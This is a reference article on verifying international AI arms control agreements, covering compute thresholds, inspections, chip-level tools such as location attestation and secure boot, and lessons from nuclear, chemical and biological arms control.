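# Verifying AI arms control agreements: technical tools and inspection access

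## What would have to be verified, and by what means?

In an AI arms control agreement, states agree to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. Most proposals would limit the largest AI systems, which companies and governments build in data centers full of specialized chips. Others would limit AI in weapons. States may hesitate to sign either kind because they fear that others will cheat. If a state complies while a rival secretly continues, it falls behind and may be no safer, since the rival's system can still do the damage the agreement was supposed to prevent.

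Verification is any process that gives one party to an agreement justified confidence that another is complying. The party that checks is the verifier and the party that has to show its compliance is the prover, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security. The verifier may be a rival government or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks on behalf of many states.

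### Training, chips and thresholds

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer processes an enormous amount of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Pre-training gives the model its general abilities, and later stages, called post-training, shape its behavior and add particular skills. Running a finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference.

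Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic on a huge scale, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers link thousands of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, to work on one job. "Compute" means either the chips or the amount of calculation done on them. Data centers are buildings that house computing equipment. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), tens of thousands of data centers exist worldwide, but only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips.

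Compute is attractive to designers of an agreement because it is physical. Algorithms and data fit on a small storage device, and electricity has countless other uses, so tracking them would require inspecting far more of a country's activity. AI chips are specialized and bulky in the quantities that matter, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones.

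Many proposals therefore rest on a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which a training run is banned or its developer must declare it. Published thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 operations to train (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The table below converts the thresholds into hardware. It assumes that an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed, so one chip working for one hour (a chip-hour) yields about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

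| Threshold (operations) | Where the figure appears | H100 chip-hours needed | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Lowest of the published proposals | 0.7 million | about 320 |
| 10^25 | European Union's AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models | 7 million | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked: duty to report | 70 million | about 32,000 |
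| 10^27 | Highest of the published proposals | 700 million | about 320,000 |

How small a cluster inspectors would have to check depends on where the cap is set. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to "large-scale" compute use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, which corresponds to the second row of the table and those below it. A cap of 10^24 would cover clusters of only a few hundred chips. Checking activity on that scale requires more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing facilities. Newer chips do more work per hour than the H100, so the chip counts in the table will keep falling.

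A threshold is also only an indirect measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart use one because nobody yet knows how to write a rule that directly separates safe from dangerous AI development, and they expect that future agreements may have to cover post-training and inference as well. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime could permanently prevent AI from reaching a given level of capability. In their view, states can use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while they prepare defenses, and could extend that period, at a higher cost, by also limiting chip production.

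An agreement could also require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, to halt work on a model that fails, or to keep the largest models out of certain military roles. Much of the checking would be the same, since the verifier must still find out which models, data and code the other side's chips have been running. This approach works less well for weapons. Baker and colleagues point out that small models may often suffice for narrow military uses, and small models barely show up in an accounting of large-scale compute.

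### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues begin with declarations, in which owners of large clusters tell the verifier, in confidence, what chips they have and what they have used them for. The verifier then has to establish that these declarations are correct and complete.

Suppose a state declares one cluster of 10,000 chips and reports that over 90 days the cluster trained a weather model and ran a chatbot. The verifier has to confirm that the report is accurate, because a false report could hide a banned training run. An accurate report can still describe a violation, such as deploying the chatbot widely without a test that the agreement requires. So the verifier must also check that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires.

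The verifier must next check that the declared work accounts for all of the chips' time. In 90 days, 10,000 chips supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If the prover can account for 95% of them, about 1.1 million remain, enough for a run of roughly 1.5 × 10^24 operations at the speed assumed above. A gap of that size could hide a run that exceeds a cap of 10^24 operations, but it would hardly matter under a cap of 10^26. The margin of error a verifier can tolerate therefore depends on the cap and the size of the cluster.

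Finally, the verifier needs confidence that the state has no other large stock of AI chips. Hidden chips might be in a separate secret site, in an undeclared part of a known data center, or in small batches across many places. Scher and Thiergart are particularly concerned about the last possibility. Techniques for training one model across distant sites are improving, and several clusters of around 5,000 chips, none of them alarming alone, could together carry out a large training run. A ban on large runs would push violators toward this method, so the verifier may have to watch fairly small data centers too.

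If the declared work is accurately described and permitted, the known chips are fully accounted for and no hidden chips exist, then no large-scale violation can have taken place. The regime is only as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten and a hidden site two times in ten, a rational violator builds the hidden site, and the chance of catching it is close to two in ten. A violator might also combine several small evasions, some in declared clusters and some outside them, each too small to stand out. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could search both inside and outside declared clusters for violations half as large as the one it fears.

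### Three classes of method

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods of verification into three classes, according to whose cooperation each one needs.

A state can use national technical means without another state's consent. The term comes from Cold War arms control, where it referred to a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. Wasil and colleagues extend it to five methods, which are remote sensing, whistleblower reports, energy monitoring, customs data analysis and financial intelligence. A large data center gives off heat, draws a great deal of power and requires large hardware purchases, all of which an outsider may notice. But a state can put the building underground or beside a power plant, buy through shell companies, or spread its chips over many small sites. Outside observation also reveals little about what software a known data center is running.

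Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and they need the permission of the state under suspicion. In a data center, inspectors could check the serial numbers of chips against a declared inventory, look for signs of tampering and examine records of training runs. In a factory, they could estimate output from the floor space and the number of lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon. At a developer, they could review code and interview staff. Wasil and colleagues judge that enough access makes a regime much more robust. They also list countermeasures, such as doctoring logs, concealing hardware and moving development to an organization that never registered as an AI developer.

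Hardware-dependent methods need rules on how manufacturers build chips. One method is location tracking, in which a chip reports roughly where it is. The other is chip-based reporting, in which the chip's low-level software signals a forbidden use. These methods could give strong assurance while revealing little about the owner's business. However, many chips already in use lack these features, so states would have to refit them or wait for them to wear out.

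The scheme is useful for diplomats because it shows which methods remain when cooperation fails. It separates technical methods from human inspection less clearly, since some inspections also depend on hardware. Wasil and colleagues concede that data center inspections will probably catch a forbidden training run only if the chips keep activity logs. Without such records, an inspector has little way of telling what the machines computed before the visit.

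Technical measures depend on people just as often. A chip-adjacent device is a monitoring processor, vetted by both sides, that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It can be added to chips already in service, but someone must first find those chips and get physical access to them. According to Baker and colleagues, security features that only leave evidence of tampering require random inspections, since the evidence is useful only if someone checks for it. A cap on the data flowing in and out of a group of chips doesn't require seeing the owner's code, but Scher and Thiergart still list physical access and monitoring among its requirements. Even if a chip reported its own location perfectly, the verifier would still want to monitor the factory, in case the manufacturer had built in a secret way around the feature.

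The difference between technical and access-based verification is one of degree. A regime based on future tamper-proof chips might need one visit to the factory and almost none afterwards, while a regime for today's chips might need cameras over every rack and inspectors on site all year. Between these extremes, a state can use better equipment to reduce the number of inspectors, or accept more inspectors in place of better equipment.

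### Can access replace the missing tools?

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, found that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed were not ready and would take years of research. They still considered many agreements verifiable even at short notice, because more access, such as physical inspection of data centers, "can often substitute for these technical approaches". The rest of this reference examines whether, and how far, that is true.

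The paper's clearest example is verifying where chips are. A chip could prove its location by timing its exchanges with servers around the world and signing the result with a secret key. However, another device could pose as the chip if an opponent extracted the key, and existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined state from doing so. The paper estimated in November 2024 that new chips with adequate security were at least two years away. A separate device fitted to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors with a chip register and security cameras could verify locations immediately if governments let them in.

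In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. They call for more research and testing before states settle on practical arrangements.

The claim depends on two assumptions. First, Scher and Thiergart assume that the opponent is a state of the highest technical skill, with physical possession of the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on deceiving the verifier. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating many times harder for such an opponent, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Weaker measures can still help, especially in combination. Second, they assume strong political will, which they compare to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but on a global scale.

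These assumptions are more compatible than they may seem. A government can fear advanced AI enough to sign a treaty and still be tempted to cheat, since it would keep the gains from a secret lead while everyone shared the risks. But the argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Inspection access requires little new technology but a great deal of consent, so relying on it makes the main difficulty political rather than technical. A government that refuses inspectors blocks both the technical tools and the access meant to substitute for them.

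Scher and Thiergart rate ruling out large training runs as difficult overall. For instance, to repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results, the two sides would need a data center they both trusted, which the paper calls "a tall order". Access also does not help where the underlying science is weak. An inspector may receive a model and every document about it and still be unable to say what it can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same work still described evaluating the most advanced models as a difficult problem.

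Other researchers reach compatible but more guarded conclusions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Baker and colleagues expect a capable state to get around methods that rely on chips and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programs, could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the level of assurance depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are. Nobody in this literature proposes relying on a state's word alone. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that outside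 oversight is still needed when developers report on themselves.

The degree of political will that Scher and Thiergart assume is not yet visible in the talks between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States had agreed, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House did not define an incident, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would share methods of testing models, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)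 reported. On November 19, Donald Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed to set up joint "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's later statement that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these accounts mentions inspections, declarations of compute or other verification. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

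## Has inspection made up for missing technology before?

In nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, governments have often had to decide whether to use inspectors to verify what their instruments could not. Sometimes inspection made up for the missing technology. At other times states could not agree on inspections, and in one case inspectors spent years checking the wrong buildings.

### A test ban lost over inspections

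In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions. A bomb that explodes in the air or the sea gives off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris, which distant sensors can pick up. A bomb buried deep enough gives off only a tremor, which can be mistaken for an earthquake. When experts from the Western and Soviet sides met in Geneva that July, they had data from only one fully contained underground test (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). That test was an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

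The experts hoped to identify explosions by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward, so the ground should move up first at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should move down first at some of them. They recommended about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. That left 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one, that only an inspection could explain.

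Over the next two years the gap seemed to widen. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China alone might have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like 5-kiloton explosions. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. In 1960 the United States proposed about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. But by 1962 better data had led American officials to expect only 10 to 15 unexplained Soviet events a year above the size that concerned them, and they lowered their demand to between eight and ten inspections. In February 1963, according to TIME's chronology, they lowered it again to seven. The Soviet Union offered two or three.

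The gap between three and seven inspections mattered. If the Soviet Union had hidden three tests among 12 unexplained earthquakes in one year, and inspectors had chosen at random among the 15 events, they would have had a 52% chance of reaching at least one test with three inspections and an 88% chance with seven. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that neither side derived its number from seismology. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much it feared spies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

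In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, proposed a way around the deadlock. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote regions with few military secrets. Washington could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and ask for two or three more in those regions alone. The extra inspections would then take place where instrument readings were most often ambiguous and the Soviets had least to hide. Wiesner judged that this arrangement would deter secret tests about as well as a general quota of five or six.

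The governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own sensors, but left underground tests legal. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

Seismology turned out to be much better than the negotiators had believed. An explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. By the late 1960s, comparing the two kinds of waves, along with other methods, gave the United States the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963. Almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes could pass for a 5-kiloton explosion. Immature technology had increased the demand for inspections beyond what one side would accept, and the two sides had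 failed to agree. Within a decade, research largely removed the doubt that the inspections were meant to resolve.

Scientists kept working on the problem without a political agreement. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which met for two decades and eventually drew members from more than 50 countries. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes the group's three worldwide trials. In 1984 stations exchanged basic measurements, mostly over the World Meteorological Organization's communication links. In 1991 they sent full recordings over faster connections, and from 1995 the group tested a prototype of a single international data center. The design became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley cites the group as evidence that rivals can test verification methods together before they agree on a treaty, although he warns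 that two decades would be too long for AI governance.

The 1996 treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but none can take place until nine more states ratify it. A recent dispute shows why this matters. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. CTBTO (2026), the organization that runs the treaty's sensors, replied that its network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so it could not determine their cause. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless and that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign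 of a test. Inspectors could look for radioactive traces and underground cavities at the site, but they have no right to go there. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, the SALT agreements of 1972, involved no inspections. Soviet negotiators rejected inspections as an opening for espionage, and both sides relied on satellites. This history comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) by Baker, who was later lead author on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

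Verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required more than satellite images. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, and it entered into force on June 1, 1988. According to FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, the Soviet factory at Votkinsk needed special attention because workers there had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. A satellite could photograph a closed railcar leaving the plant, but the image could not show which missile was inside.

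The solution was portal monitoring, a permanent watch on everything that leaves a site. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah, at a plant that had made stages of the American Pershing II missile. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the arrangement lasted 13 years. The inspectors never entered the factories. Any object large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through designated gates, with advance notice, and inspectors there measured or weighed it. Fences and sensors covered the rest of the perimeter. This let the host prove that no banned missile was leaving the site, without revealing how it built the permitted ones.

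Even these inspectors depended on a machine called CargoScan, an oversized X-ray system that the Americans installed at Votkinsk to look inside railcars. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready for use, and a Soviet missile left the plant during the dispute. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point in the treaty's history. Officials then agreed on technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns, and inspectors had the system working by the end of the month, according to FAS. A commission in Geneva already handled such problems, and a few months earlier the two governments had signed a detailed agreement on equipment and procedures. Without the commission and the agreement, the dispute could have stopped the monitoring for much longer.

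The treaty also allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The later START I and New START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons, and Baker puts the annual quotas across all three treaties at 10 to 28. These small quotas could work because each side had declared how many missiles it kept at each base. A single visit to a base could expose a false figure, and the state did not know which bases inspectors would choose. Most inspections involved only counting and measuring. New START dropped portal monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, and had inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles.

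Across the three treaties, Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors had left Votkinsk years before, and short-notice visits had never covered undeclared sites. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, especially by the country's own satellites and radar. The treaty nonetheless lapsed on August 2, 2019, six months after the United States gave notice (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). New START expired in early 2026, and nothing had replaced it by that April (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The right to inspect ended with these treaties, but each side kept its satellites.

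### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience inspecting an industry with both peaceful and military uses. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. Each state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, and put seals and cameras on stored material so they don't have to remeasure it at every visit.

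The agency designs these checks to have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of enough of the most sensitive material for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. It visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a theft before the state could finish a bomb. According to Baker, no state has tried to take enough material for a weapon from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard agreements for treaty members.

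Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities while under the same kind of agreement. Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and parts of the secret program operated in buildings next door. The outside world learned the program's extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had regular access, but almost entirely to places that the state had chosen to declare. The negotiators of the early 1970s had assumed that intelligence agencies would find hidden plants, that few states could build all the equipment they needed, and that governments would never accept wider searches.

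After 1991 the agency began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. It also negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that more than half of the states concerned have since adopted. The protocol requires states to report related activities, such as making centrifuges for enriching uranium, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit the sites of these activities at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, although a state may say it cannot provide access and offer a nearby alternative.

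Wider access was useful partly because laboratories could test the samples inspectors collected. If an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, a laboratory can find traces of uranium on the cloth even after the equipment has gone. In Iran, samples from three suspected sites contained uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. At least some of the leads on these sites had come from other states, and Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding hidden sites.

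It is still unclear how well the protocol would work against a determined violator. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. Clearing a state of suspicion can also take a long time. For 2021, the agency had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared activities.

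In North Korea, inspectors detected the problem, but diplomats failed to stop the program. Soon after the country accepted safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, years after the inspectors' discovery, built nuclear weapons.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors some of the widest access rights in arms control. Inspectors routinely visit declared sites, and any member can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

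Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. A government that requests one must also accuse another state openly, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, since a state can't be sure that its rivals will never use it. But challenge inspections can find hidden sites only if some government is willing to make the accusation.

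The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. The Soviet Union was one of its founding members and ran a large secret weapons program under the cover of civilian research. A defecting scientist described the program to British officials in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

States later tried and failed to add a verification protocol to the convention. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology itself. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building that houses it may contain legitimate trade secrets. Missile silos, by contrast, are large, fixed and easy to recognize from above. Daley places AI data centers between the two. Their buildings and power supplies are visible, but the same chips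 can run both permitted and forbidden work.

### Who has done the inspecting

Two analyses from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Both use the same database of 99 verified compliance mechanisms (separate provisions for checking compliance) from treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 31.

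In agreements between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues found this arrangement in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). Agreements among many states are more evenly divided, as the table shows.

| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms (61) | Multilateral mechanisms (38) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| An international organization, new or existing | 5% | 47% |

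Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of states involved. Two states can organize visits to each other, but a treaty with many members could require hundreds of separate arrangements, which would be hard to coordinate. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. By this precedent, an AI agreement between the United States and China alone would rely on American and Chinese inspectors, while a broad treaty would probably need a neutral inspection body.

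International organizations also use remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and sensor networks, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. That may partly reflect what they inspect, since a camera is more useful in a store of nuclear material than on a mobile missile. For an AI regime, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as the main layer and inspections as the second layer. Organizations also run nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21% of all mechanisms.

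The database records what states agreed to, so it can't show which arrangements caught violators. It also leaves out proposals that failed, such as the inspections that would have made a complete test ban possible in 1963. A negotiator who looked only at the agreements states reached would underestimate how often disputes over access prevent one.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

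Baker argues that, with the right preparation, verifying limits on AI would be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have already managed. The argument covers only training on large numbers of specialized chips. For each likely objection, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that faced a similar or greater difficulty and still succeeded.

The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so there is a precedent for disclosing the locations of data centers, which owners may not want to reveal. Baker roughly estimates that AI inspections would directly cost no more than states accept for nuclear safeguards, though they would also interrupt work. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Governments lack laws and habits for inspecting AI, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors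 began with research reactors and later covered all nuclear facilities in a state, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of their long-range forces.

This argument depends mainly on two kinds of preparation. States would need a limited verification system that they could expand quickly when the political will appeared, and secure, affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's secrets, such as logs that show any tampering. Baker assumes that inspectors would work with such chip features. The study therefore supports combining access with technology, and offers less support for the idea that access can replace technology that does not yet exist.

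In Daley's account, the difficulties make each other worse, which is a reason not to consider the objections separately. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement there use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. The test ban talks followed part of this pattern, when new doubts about seismology led Washington to insist on more inspections than Moscow would accept. Baker's precedents show that states have managed each difficulty somewhere, but not that two states could manage all of them at once for a technology that both consider decisive.

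The comparison also depends on what inspectors can measure. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and they leave traces that a laboratory can find long afterwards, but a forbidden calculation leaves no such trace unless the chips keep logs. Missile inspectors also had an easier task, because they could recognize a banned missile by its size. Nuclear and missile inspections resemble counting chips much more than finding out what the chips have computed.

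Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three more differences. The first is that AI chips are dual-use. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can test for a substance. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power plants can also enrich it for bombs, but an inspector can measure how far a sample has been enriched. There is no equally simple measurement for a dangerous AI model. A compute threshold avoids some of this problem because inspectors would check the amount of compute used instead of judging the model's capabilities.

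Pay is another difficulty. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organization also loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years. Inspectors who check serial numbers and seals don't need to be leading AI researchers, but those who assess an advanced model probably do.

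The speed of change in AI may be the hardest problem for inspection to adapt to. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months. The Additional Protocol came years after Iraq had exposed the weakness in nuclear safeguards, and many states have still not adopted it. If an AI agreement took as long to correct its mistakes, inspectors would be relying on checks that developers had already found ways around.

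Finally, the strategic situation may differ. Baker acknowledges that governments are probably less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification, though this could change as the risks grow. Daley argues that some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, so neither expected to win by getting slightly ahead. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has less reason to let inspectors reveal that lead or slow its progress.

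## What can the technical tools do, and what is missing?

An AI chip looks the same whatever it is computing, so engineers have proposed tools that would provide evidence of where a chip is, what software it runs, what data it exchanges and how heavily it is used. Cloud companies already use some of these tools to protect their customers from hackers. A treaty would test the tools much harder, because a state that intends to cheat would own the chips and want the security features to fail, whereas the owner of a commercial data center wants them to work.

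### Location attestation

Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature, but only a holder of the key can produce it. To locate the chip, a server at a known place sends it a number, which the chip signs and returns at once. The number is random so that the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The server times the exchange. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so if the answer arrives within that time, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the chip's location to the area where their ranges overlap.

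Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in empty space and rarely take a straight path, so the method can usually identify a chip's country or region but not its building. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. A relay near the server doesn't help either, because the signal must still travel to the chip and back. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

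A correct answer proves only that a holder of the key is inside the circle. A state that copied the key into another device could secretly move the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key already built into Nvidia's H100 is safe from such an attack. The method also does not show what the chip is being used for, and it cannot find chips that were never enrolled.

The US Congress is considering location checks to stop chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give officials a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released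 the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the defense bill includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress is on track to pass the defense bill within days.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.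 Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet uses similar technology to track its own AI chips.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations of timed location checks on H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

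Under the March version of the Chip Security Act, inspections could substitute for location technology, because "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's site also qualify as a security mechanism (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, and argues for random or short-notice visits.

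A law of this kind would only partly help verify a treaty. It would cover exported chips, but not chips that stay in the United States or those that China makes for itself. It is also aimed at smugglers, who mostly want to resell working chips. A state hiding a forbidden training run would be a stronger opponent, because it could assign a specialist laboratory to extract the keys.

### Secure boot and confidential computing

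Other security features could provide evidence of what a chip is running. A chip with secure boot starts by running a small program stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then checks the one that follows. The chip can sign a report of what it loaded. Confidential computing adds a protected area where code and data stay hidden even from the machine's owner.

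Baker and colleagues describe how these features could be used to verify an agreement. The prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the model and data will be. Trusted system software checks this declaration against what the code does. It then runs any tests the agreement requires, and the chip signs a certificate. The certificate could confirm, for instance, that a particular model came from particular code and data, without disclosing any of them. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

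The prover might throw away the certificate for a forbidden job. To prevent this, each chip could track how many certificates it has issued, using a counter that can only increase. The verifier could also check whether the certificates account for all of the chips' time.

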